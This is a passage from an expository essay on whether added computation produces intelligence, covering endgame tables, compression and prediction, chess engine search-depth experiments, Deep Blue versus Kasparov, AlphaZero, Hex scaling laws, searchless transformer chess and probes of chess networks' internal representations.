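| All with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 | 18.4 terabytes |
| Eight pieces, with opposing pawns | 5.0 × 10^14 | 69 terabytes |
| All with eight pieces | 3.8 × 10^16 | About 1,700 terabytes (estimate) |
| All legal positions | 4.8 × 10^44 | About 2 × 10^31 terabytes (estimate) |

Both estimates assume about 0.35 bits per position, the rate in the seven-piece tables. The full table would be about 10^30 times the size of the seven-piece set. Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 arrangements of pieces remain if promoted pieces are left out, but a table of those would still be too large to build.

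In positions with up to seven pieces, an endgame table plays better than every engine and every grandmaster, but it is useless for anything else. It has no entry for a position with eight pieces, and like Deep Blue, it would need reworking if the rules changed.

The complete table for chess would take up 10^31 terabytes, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Given enough time and memory, a short program could regenerate every entry from the rules by working backward from finished games. Perfect chess therefore requires a great deal of computation but almost no information beyond the rules. Conversation also requires facts that no known short program could generate, such as the history of France or the side effects of aspirin. This is one reason to expect chess programs and language models to respond differently to scale. A chess program can play better with more computation without learning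 anything about the world, whereas a language model has to acquire facts first.

### Why real systems have to compress

At one bit per atom, the full chess table would fit in a cube of diamond about 100 kilometres on a side. Block's table would be far larger. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations of a hundred sentences each, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

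Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his target is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That reasonably defends the philosophical point, but it gives up any claim about machines that people could build. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that because the table is finite, nothing in computability theory stops a computer from passing Turing's test. The open question is what resources the computer would need, and in particular whether anything much smaller than the table could pass.

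Many philosophers have argued that a small program that passed the Turing test would have to contain concepts and some capacity for learning and reasoning, because nothing else could explain how it handles so many conversations with so little storage. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but does not endorse its consequence, that two programs with identical behaviour could differ in intelligence because one is exponentially larger. Block also offers a counterexample, a computer that simulates every particle in a philosopher's body. It would produce good philosophy without an enormous lookup table, but Block thinks it would only be calculating trajectories. Few people accept this as readily as they accept that a lookup table isn't intelligent, and the simulated philosopher would at least be reasoning in some sense.

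### Does good compression require understanding?

Prediction and compression are the same task. Arithmetic coding can use any predictor to compress files, and it uses about −log₂(p) bits for a symbol that the predictor gave probability p. A language model's training error is the same quantity in different units, so lowering the error means compressing the text better.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used a murder mystery to illustrate why predicting text might lead to understanding. If the detective is about to name the culprit, a model can predict the name reliably only by working out from the clues who did it. Finzi and colleagues add that the mystery's author didn't have to solve anything, because the author picked the murderer and planted the clues. A predictor may therefore need abilities that the process that produced its data never used.

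The researchers tested this with sequences of eight symbols in which the chance of each next symbol depended on the current one. The model received a table of these chances with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to use the entries it was given and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Trained models reached the accuracy that requires doing both, although the program that generated the data does no estimation.

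The murder mystery also shows why understanding might come late. Raising the probability of the culprit's name from 10% to 90% saves about 3 bits, in a novel that might take 300,000 bits to encode. Learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases saves far more, and ordinary zip programs exploit some of these patterns without understanding the text. A model could therefore compress the novel very well by everyday standards and still fail to identify the culprit.

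*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives a practical example of the link between prediction and compression. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. It shrank image patches to 43% of their original size and speech recordings to 16%, beating the specialised formats PNG (59%) and FLAC (30%). But Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, and the test files only one. Kolmogorov's measure includes the size of the program as well as the data, so by that measure the compressed version was far larger than the original files.

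*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that language models that compressed unfamiliar text better also had higher average scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and that the relationship was almost linear. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic relationship for models that write code. A short stretch of a logarithmic curve looks nearly straight, so the two results may be compatible. Neither result shows that compression causes the skill, since models with more training tend to improve at both.

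In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the intelligence of current AI comes mostly from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly harness it. According to company figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the average error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These errors are measured in natural logarithms, so the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. The murder mystery suggests that the last few bits may be the ones that matter, which could explain why such a modest-looking gain came with such a large change in ability.

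Compression can't be the whole explanation, however. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), both have an error of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came from training after the prediction stage, which can help a model make much better use of what it has learned without compressing any better.

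### No free lunch, and a world with patterns

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that no learning method beats any other on questions it hasn't seen, when results are averaged over every possible way of assigning answers to questions. These no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that a general learner is impossible. Predicting the last bit of a ten-bit string is a simple example. There are 1,024 such strings, and for any first nine bits, exactly one string continues with 0 and one with 1. Averaged over all the strings, every prediction method, including Solomonoff's, therefore gets the tenth bit right half the time.

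The usual reply is that real learners don't face the average of all possible problems. Almost all of the possible assignments are noise, just as almost all million-bit strings have no short program. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real datasets are highly compressible and that neural networks, even before training, are biased towards simple patterns. If so, one learning method can do well on many real problems, and the theorems only guarantee that it does badly on problems that hardly ever come up. Legg's result is harder to answer this way, because the sequence that defeats each predictor is fairly simple rather than noise. But there is no reason to expect that particular sequence to arise in nature, although an opponent with a copy of the predictor might produce it.

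Chess has plenty of structure by this standard. If wins, draws and losses were equally common and fell at random, recording the result of each position would take 1.58 bits. The seven-piece tables use only 0.35 bits per position, even though they also store the distance to the next capture or pawn move. Some of the reduction comes from clever encoding and from results that aren't equally common, but the rest comes from regularities that a learner could also find. If the results were random, studying a million positions would not help predict the next one.

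Some kinds of data contain more learnable structure than others. Finzi and colleagues estimated how much structure small models could extract from text, chess games and images, and found the most in text and the least in images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel. This may help explain why training on text has improved so many other skills, while training on images generally hasn't. However, their measure includes every kind of structure, and a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to its next task.

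## Experiments that give chess engines more search

Chess is a good test of what computation can do by itself, because perfect play needs little information beyond the rules. An experimenter can let an engine look further ahead without changing its code. Programmers have run this experiment since the early 1980s, and more search has made engines stronger almost every time.

### How an engine looks ahead

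Most engines build on a method called minimax. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on down to a chosen depth. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so an evaluation function scores the last position in each line. A basic one counts material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Better ones also score features such as king safety and pawn structure. The program then works backwards. A position with White to move gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest, on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. The program plays the move with the best score for its side.

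Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose White can choose between moves A and B. Scores are in pawns, and positive numbers are good for White. Black's best reply to A leads to +1. The program then examines B, and the first reply it tries leads to −2. It can reject B without checking Black's other replies, because this one already makes B worse than A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same final score as the full search.

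Alpha-beta pruning saves the most work when the search tries the best moves first, and it saves none with the worst possible ordering. Take a search of ten half-moves, five by each player, with 35 legal moves per position, a typical number. Full minimax has to score 35^10 final positions, or about 2.8 × 10^15. With ideal ordering, alpha-beta only has to show that White can get at least a certain score and no more. To show that White can get at least that score, it follows one good move at each of White's turns and every reply at each of Black's, which leads to 35^5 final positions. To show that White can get no more, it follows every move by White and one good reply by Black, which leads to another 35^5. The total is about 10^8. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so the full search would have taken it 160 days and the pruned search half a second.

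Programmers therefore work hard on move ordering. They commonly have the program search one half-move deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous search. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists this among the refinements that make alpha-beta so effective, along with storing results for positions that recur by another route and searching some lines more deeply than others.

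Under ideal pruning, each extra half-move multiplies the work by the square root of 35, or about 6. Real programs came close to that. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn that an engine must run six times faster to search one half-move deeper.

### One half-move deeper

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs pioneered the cleanest kind of test, in which a program plays copies of itself that search one half-move more or less, so depth is the only difference. He used Belle, then the world computer champion. In his 1982 experiment, which covered 100 games at depths of three to eight half-moves, each extra half-move added 246 Elo points on average. A second experiment, with Joe Condon, covered 300 games at depths of four to nine and gave 217 points. Other teams repeated the test with their own programs in the 1990s and got between 195 and 232.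 If each extra half-move takes six times as much computation, these results come to roughly 75 to 95 points per doubling of speed.

Researchers expected the gain to shrink at greater depths, but the early results didn't clearly show it. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) explains that they couldn't have, because most of the matches had only 16 to 20 games. If the deeper version scores 15 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its expected score is 56% to 94%, equivalent to a lead of 40 to 480 Elo points. Heinz calculated that a match needs at least 1,000 games.

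Heinz then played those games, 14,650 in total, with the commercial engine Fritz 6. In each match, one copy of the engine played another that searched a half-move deeper. The copies played each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

| Depths (half-moves) | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Rating gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 | 4.2 |
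| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 | 5.6 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 | 4.4 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 | 4.0 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 | 4.1 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 | 3.8 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 | 3.0 |

The returns from deeper search diminish, at least for Fritz 6. The gain from each step halved between seven and twelve half-moves, although each step still took several times as much computation as the one before.

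Another kind of test showed no such slowdown. Robert Hyatt and Newborn ran the engine Crafty on 347 positions and recorded how often searching one half-move deeper changed its preferred move. The rate stayed at around 15% to 17% from the ninth half-move to the fourteenth. Heinz got about 15% with another engine, even at the sixteenth half-move. These results are compatible with the slowdown if the later changes matter less, for instance because they replace a good move with one that is only slightly better.

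Later experiments doubled or halved the computation instead of counting half-moves. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a post by the LessWrong user Hippke, tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the leading open-source engine. The tests started at 17.5 million positions per move and halved that number twelve times, to about 4,300. Increasing the search sixteenfold, from 4,300 positions to 68,000, added 899 Elo points. The next sixteenfold increase added 403, and the last added 97. The last figure is rough because the matches with the most search had only about 100 games each. The point where the gains level off also varies between engines. Still, computation alone improved the program by about 1,400 points, which is roughly the gap between a club player and a world champion.

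### Why the gains shrink at the top

Some of the flattening comes from the way Elo ratings treat draws, because strong engines draw most of their games against each other. If an engine draws 90% of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, the opponent scores 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points. More search could not increase the opponent's lead in that match, because it already plays perfectly.

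*Time odds matches* reports that Stockfish 14 gained 38 rating points when its time went from one second to two, with 84.1% of the games drawn. Its score of 55.4% implies about five wins for every loss. Fritz 6 gained 84 points on its last step, which more than doubled its search, with three wins for every loss. Stockfish won a larger share of its decisive games than Fritz did but gained less than half as many points.

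The effect is even clearer with more time. In the Stockfish developers' *Useful data*, a copy with eight times as long to think won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. That is worth 218 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, even though the opponent almost never won. In Adam Hair's tests of the engine Gaviota, reported in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the gain per doubling fell much less once draws were left out. Draws can't account for the whole fall, though, because Fritz's wins per loss also fell, from 5.6 to 3.0.

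The choice of openings also affects the size of the measured lead. Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 72 points when games start from ordinary openings, and by 164 when they start from positions that already favour one side. The engines were the same in both tests, and the lead was larger in the second because fewer games were drawn. The developers therefore also measure how much more time the older version needs to break even, which in these games is about 16 times as much.

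If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, there has to be some limit to ratings within any pool of strong players. According to the Stockfish FAQ, a level evaluation between equally strong copies of the engine already means a nearly 100% chance of a draw. In *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extrapolated from time-doubling matches of the engine Komodo and estimated that the gains would vanish, and every game end in a draw, at a rating of about 3700 to 3800. Stockfish 14 was rated about 3700 when it gained its 38 points, though on a different list. In ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), the company's co-founder Frederic Friedel predicted that nothing will ever pass 4000, and said the reason "lies in the game". Such a limit would be specific to chess, so it wouldn't tell us how far more computation can go on problems where nobody is close to perfect.

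### Faster computers or better programs?

Between 1984 and 2020, the top rating on the Swedish list of chess programs rose from 1631 to far above any human's. The computers got faster every few years, but the programs also changed. Grace estimated an average gain of about 50 points a year over four decades and attributed roughly half of it to hardware, but called the estimates very noisy. In 2008 the Swedish testers moved to machines with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average rating rose by 120 points. But two versions of the engine Rybka, released a few years apart, differed by about 200 points on equal hardware.

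Faster hardware also seems to help less than it used to. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) says that people once estimated that each doubling of speed added 50 points, but that the estimate was by then closer to 30.

Running new programs on old machines separates the two causes better. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), an earlier post by Hippke, slowed Stockfish 8 down and estimated that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. Hippke's 2021 recalculation changed this to a home computer from about 1997, still about nine years before home computers reached that level with the programs of their day. These dates depend on matching engine ratings to human ones and on guessing the speed of old hardware, so they could easily be off by a few years. But Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating by examining roughly 100,000 positions per move, while Deep Blue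 could examine 36 billion in three minutes, and that gap is too large for such errors to explain.

The opposite experiment runs old programs on new machines. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster in those years, so better software was worth five doublings of computation while better hardware provided three. The eightfold speedup closed 189 rating points of the gap between the two versions. This is half of the gap if it is 379 points, as on a rating list that includes many engines, but only 30% if it is 631, as in Stockfish's matches against itself. Self-play exaggerates rating differences, which is also a reason to be careful with the numbers from Belle and Fritz.

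One especially large gain in playing strength came from better evaluation. Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network to score positions, and in tests with equal time it performed about 170 to 220 points better than Stockfish 11, depending on the openings.

Better pruning reduces the number of positions an engine has to examine. From the starting position, Stockfish 9 examined 27,933 positions to reach a nominal depth of ten half-moves, and Stockfish 17 examined 3,634. Even ideal alpha-beta would need several million. Modern engines need far fewer because they skip moves that merely look bad, or search them less deeply, using rules that programmers have tuned over huge numbers of test games. Unlike alpha-beta, this can miss the best move, but it improves play because the engine can spend the time it saves on more promising lines.

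Hardware and software interact, so the credit for stronger play can't be divided cleanly between them. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in very fast games, and about 16 times as long in slower ones, so the newer software helps more when there is more computation to use. Hippke likewise found that modern software had a smaller advantage on the very oldest machines.

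Chess engines' dependence on pruning is a serious problem for anyone who cites chess as proof that adding computation is enough. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have searched six half-moves deep in three minutes without pruning, or twelve with ideal pruning. Searching twelve without pruning would have taken it more than 500 years per move. Belle already searched deeper than six half-moves in the early 1980s, when it played at roughly the level of a strong amateur. Without pruning, half a century of faster chips would have added only a few half-moves to the search.

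Alpha-beta is only a few lines of code, so a defender of the scaling hypothesis can fairly say that a simple system remains simple when it is added. That is harder to say of Stockfish's later pruning rules and evaluation, which took many people years of testing. The experiments support the narrower claim that once somebody has found a search method that uses computation well, more computation makes an engine much stronger, though the gains shrink as the engine improves.

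### What Kasparov saw in Deep Blue

Kasparov's two matches against Deep Blue let the world's best player judge whether more search produces new kinds of behaviour. In the first game of the 1996 match, the machine sacrificed a pawn with no obvious way to win it back. A strong human might have justified the sacrifice because it damaged Black's pawn structure and opened the board. Kasparov wrote in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he had believed a computer would never make such a move, and that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table".

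Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so it had not scored the move as a sacrifice. Six moves by each side are twelve half-moves, about the depth that ideal pruning allows in three minutes at Deep Blue's speed. A slightly shallower search would probably have scored the same move as losing a pawn and rejected it. A steady increase in search depth can therefore abruptly change how a program plays, from rejecting a sacrifice to making it, with no change in how the program works.

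Kasparov asked whether a pawn sacrifice he would have made himself counts as intelligent if the machine makes it for completely different reasons. Block would say that the reasons matter. Knowing the machine's reasons reassured Kasparov, and he used them to plan his play. He varied the order of moves in a familiar opening, avoided giving the machine anything concrete to calculate towards, and won the match. If the sacrifice had come from a general understanding of pawn structure, this plan should have worked less well.

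IBM's team returned in 1997 with a machine that was faster and had more chess knowledge. It had 480 special chips, but the team called chip speed "secondary" in its design slides from the Hot Chips conference. They set out to include every evaluation term in the chess books, as well as terms for every known weakness of computers. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, also called speed secondary, though still important. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the win to a combination of the chips, parallel search, search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The rematch wasn't a clean test of scale because so much besides speed had changed.

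Kasparov won the first game, but its ending puzzled him. Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched to a terrible one. Kasparov's team reportedly stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that a bug had made the program play a random move.

The second game troubled Kasparov more. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material with its queen and made quiet moves that kept Black shut in. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov called this "a very human sense of danger" and asked IBM to disclose how the machine had done it. In ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the grandmaster John Nunn explains in ordinary chess terms that White denied Black time to hit back with a pawn advance in the centre. The engine Komodo 8 later found that White would have kept a strong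 advantage even after the tempting queen move, if it had followed up correctly. The choice was therefore good but less decisive than it had seemed, and a machine with Deep Blue's search and added evaluation terms could plausibly have found it without any sense of danger.

Kasparov also resigned that game in a position where, he later wrote, a piece sacrifice might have saved him. By then he was overestimating the machine, and he trusted it not to miss such a sacrifice, but it had missed this one.

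In these games, the effects of deep calculation, hand-written chess knowledge and a programming error all looked to an expert like signs of intelligence. More search did help produce play that experts hadn't thought computers capable of. But how intelligent the play looked was poor evidence of what had caused it, and one of the causes, the programming error, involved no intelligence.

### Thousands of points, one game

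Silver's *Komodo 8* (2014) pointed out that an engine on a smartphone could already outperform Deep Blue. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* says Deep Blue's win drew much of its attention because people associated chess with general intelligence. The leading programs have gained more than 2,000 rating points since the mid-1980s, but none of the extra strength carried over to other tasks.

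A chess engine searches using rules that define chess moves and an evaluation function that scores chess positions, so a faster computer only lets it visit more chess positions. Searching doesn't change the engine's code or parameters, so even after a billion positions it has learned nothing that it could use outside chess.

The search method, alpha-beta, is much more general. Programmers have used it to build champion checkers programs and strong Othello programs, and Heinz cites experiments on search depth in both games. But for each game, people had to program the rules and work out what makes a position good. Alpha-beta can search any two-player game of this kind once it has both, and more search doesn't provide either.

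## Experiments that train networks to play board games

Unlike a conventional engine, DeepMind's AlphaZero trains on the results of its own searches, so more computation can change what the program has learned as well as how far ahead it searches.

### How AlphaZero trains itself

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses one neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that predicts the result. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

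To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of 800 simulations during training. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability according to the network, that have led to good values, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates that position, and the program includes the value in the running average of every move along the way. The program then picks a move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that went through it.

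Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of only 2%. A few simulations try it anyway, and the resulting positions have high values. Later simulations choose it more often, until it has 70% of the visits. Training then pushes the network's probability for the sacrifice towards 70%, so the next search of a similar position starts from a better guess.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the error that training reduces for each position is

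(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the final result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. The sum is over the legal moves, and for each move, π is its share of the search's visits and p is the probability the network gave it. The first part trains the network to predict results. The second, which closely resembles a language model's error, trains it to predict each move's share of the visits. A better network improves the next searches, which then provide better targets for training it.

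Silver and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings to train AlphaZero for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. It won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The two programs ran on very different hardware, so the match doesn't compare the methods with equal computing power. AlphaZero also won 90 of 100 games against the champion shogi program Elmo, and 60 of 100 against DeepMind's earlier Go program AlphaGo Zero.

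*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The chess network couldn't take in a shogi position, because the two games use different boards and piece encodings. The general learning method therefore produced networks that were each as narrow as Deep Blue. The method also needs exact rules and a task that a computer can practise millions of times. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, and few tasks outside games allow that much practice.

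### Training computation in Hex

Self-play lets an experimenter increase training computation while keeping the learning method fixed, so it is a nearly ideal way to test the scaling hypothesis. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, ran such a test on Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same on any size of board, so Jones could also vary the difficulty by changing the board size.

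Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged in size from a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units. Jones saved copies of the networks at many stages of training and had them play about 700 million games against one another. The best networks matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

On each board, the best rating for a given amount of training computation is flat at first, while the networks play no better than at random. It then climbs by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, and flattens again at perfect play. Doubling the computation therefore adds about 150 points, which gives an expected score of 70% against a network trained with half as much. Jones rounds this to two thirds and points out that the odds are the same in a much simpler game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it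 has units of computation and the highest number wins.

Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9 × 9 board needs over 100,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Curves fitted to results on the small boards predicted results on the larger ones well.

Jones had wondered whether the ratings would jump, as they might if a network suddenly learned an important idea, but they rose smoothly. This is only weak evidence against sudden new behaviour, because a rating averages over many games and one new idea might barely change it. The flat start of the curve is also a kind of threshold, since the amount of computation that produces perfect play on the smallest board produces only random play on the largest.

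Jones also measured how well training can replace search. On the 9 × 9 board, a network trained ten times as much needed about one-fifteenth of the search to play equally well. For example, a network that examined 480 positions per move would need to examine only 32 after ten times the training. Training is done once but search is repeated at every move, so extra training saves computation overall in a program that will play many games. The result surprised Jones, who had expected search to require much less computation than training, since search only has to find a good move in one position while training has to improve play in all of them.

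### When larger networks play worse

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar curves for Connect Four and for Pentago, a five-in-a-row game played on a board whose quarters rotate. Doubling the number of parameters added about 105 Elo points in both games when training time was plentiful. Doubling the training computation added about 65 points when the networks were the best size for each amount of computation. The gains continued until the networks were close to perfect play. It isn't clear why computation helped so much more in Hex, but one difference is that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed.

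*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), a later study by the same researchers, found two exceptions to this pattern. Ratings in checkers and in Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Other training settings produced stronger Oware players, so the networks had not reached perfect play.

The likely cause is that players of these games keep removing pieces, so many different games finish in the same few nearly empty positions, which then appear very often in the training data. The largest Oware networks became better at judging these endings and worse at judging openings. The loss mattered more than the gain, because a little search can solve the endings anyway, while a mistake in the opening can lose the game. During training, the largest network's average error kept falling even as its error on openings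 rose. The explanation is still tentative, since simply removing the late positions from the training data doesn't fix the problem.

A larger network can also fail to play better when training time is limited. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a 6.3-million-parameter chess network trained in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. A larger version only matched its strength in the training time available. The smooth curves for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago describe the best network for each compute budget, so enlarging a particular network may not help.

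### Chess without search

Jones's exchange rate suggests that enough training might make search unnecessary. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this in chess by training transformers to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations. They had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position from ten million Lichess games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the highest, without searching through the opponent's replies.

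The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans. It also solved 95% of 10,000 puzzles, almost none of which started from a position in the training data, so it can't have relied on memory alone.

Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two pools of players may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs are better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids calling such networks "grandmaster" because of this gap.

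The network also had some help from search. It sometimes failed to finish a won game because several moves looked equally winning and it switched between plans. So when its top five moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. This help affects only games that are nearly won, but the rating of 2895 includes it.

The network learned nearly everything about good moves from Stockfish's searches, so most of the search had moved from run time to training. It also played worse than Stockfish. In a tournament among programs, versions with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters were rated 2025, 2259 and 2299, while Stockfish, with the time limit it had when producing the training data, was rated 2711. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap.

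Search still makes a trained network play much better. In the same tournament, AlphaZero gained nearly 500 points from 400 simulations per move. The small network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

A small change to the game also shows how narrow the skill is. Chess960 keeps the usual moves but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the network of Ruoss and colleagues drops towards amateur level in this variant. A human grandmaster can't rely on memorised openings in Chess960 but remains a very strong player.

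### A network designed for chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, and its recent networks play well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of them, using a single pass per move, won all five games against a human player rated over 2100.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the chessboard. It has one list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and its attention step includes an adjustment that depends on the position and can, for example, link squares a rook's move apart or concentrate on king moves late in the game. The researchers trained it on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move, then compared it with other networks without search.

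| Network | Parameters | Operations per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, smallest | 9 million | 14 billion | 2044 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, middle | 136 million | 215 billion | 2257 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest | 270 million | 427 billion | 2299 |
| Older Leela network, scoring every move | 195 million | 249 billion | 2168 |
| Chessformer, one pass | 191 million | 7.6 billion | 2374 |
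| Chessformer, scoring every move | 191 million | 152 billion | 2466 |

Chessformer, using a single pass, beat the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues with less than a fiftieth of the computation. The training data also differed, so the result can't be credited to the design alone. Monroe and colleagues controlled for this by training small networks on the same data, and the chess-specific attention added 83 points over a standard way of encoding the squares. In the full Leela engine, which uses search, Chessformer added more than 100 points, and Leela later won several online tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

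Chess networks therefore depend on redesign, much as search-based chess engines do. The new design also makes the network more specialised because, as Monroe and colleagues note, its attention adjustment works only for chess.

### What the networks represent

Researchers often use linear probes to find out how a network arrives at its moves. When a network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a formula, w·h + b, whose weights researchers fit so that the result predicts some fact about the position, such as whether White's king is in danger, and then test on new positions. Since the probe can only add up weighted numbers, a high score means the layer already holds the information in an easily readable form.

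In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. The probes detected many of these concepts more accurately as training went on, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. It learned roughly what the pieces were worth before it learned much about king safety. As Neumann and Gros point out, the study covered only a few concepts that people had defined in advance, so it couldn't find ideas that humans don't have.

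Probes have other limits. AlphaZero receives the whole board as input, so a probe could extract the number of pieces even from an untrained network. Researchers therefore need to compare results from the trained network with results from an untrained one. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the concept. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it when choosing a move.

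Adam Karvonen's Chess-GPT (2024) addresses some of these problems. It is a small language model with 50 million parameters, trained only to predict the next character in transcripts of Lichess games. It was given neither a board nor the rules, yet almost all its moves were legal, and linear probes could read the contents of about 99% of squares from its internal activations. The probes did much worse on an untrained copy of the model.

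Karvonen then tested whether the model used this information. He changed the model's internal numbers so that, according to the probe, a piece had disappeared from the board. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from about 40% to about 90%. The model's choice of move therefore depended on those numbers. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) hypothesizes that this is true of such models in general. Based on this hypothesis, it builds an opponent that picks legal moves to make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible.

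Chess-GPT also estimated how strong the players were, which helps predict their moves. In one test, Karvonen shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction associated with strong players, and the model won up to 2.6 times as many games. It had been playing below its ability because its task was to continue a game as the players would have, whether they were good or bad.

Erik Jenner and colleagues used a similar intervention in 2024 to test whether a Leela network looks ahead within a single pass. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the network as having 15 layers, about 109 million parameters and a separate list of numbers for each square. Jenner's team took a position with a strong combination and altered it slightly so that the combination no longer worked. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered position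 into the network's processing of the original, and measured how far the probability of the right move fell. The square where the player's second move in the combination would land was unusually important. A probe could also identify that second move 92% of the time.

The team chose positions with one clearly best line, so their result shows that the network can look ahead but not that it always does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies the same network, argues that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override the look-ahead.

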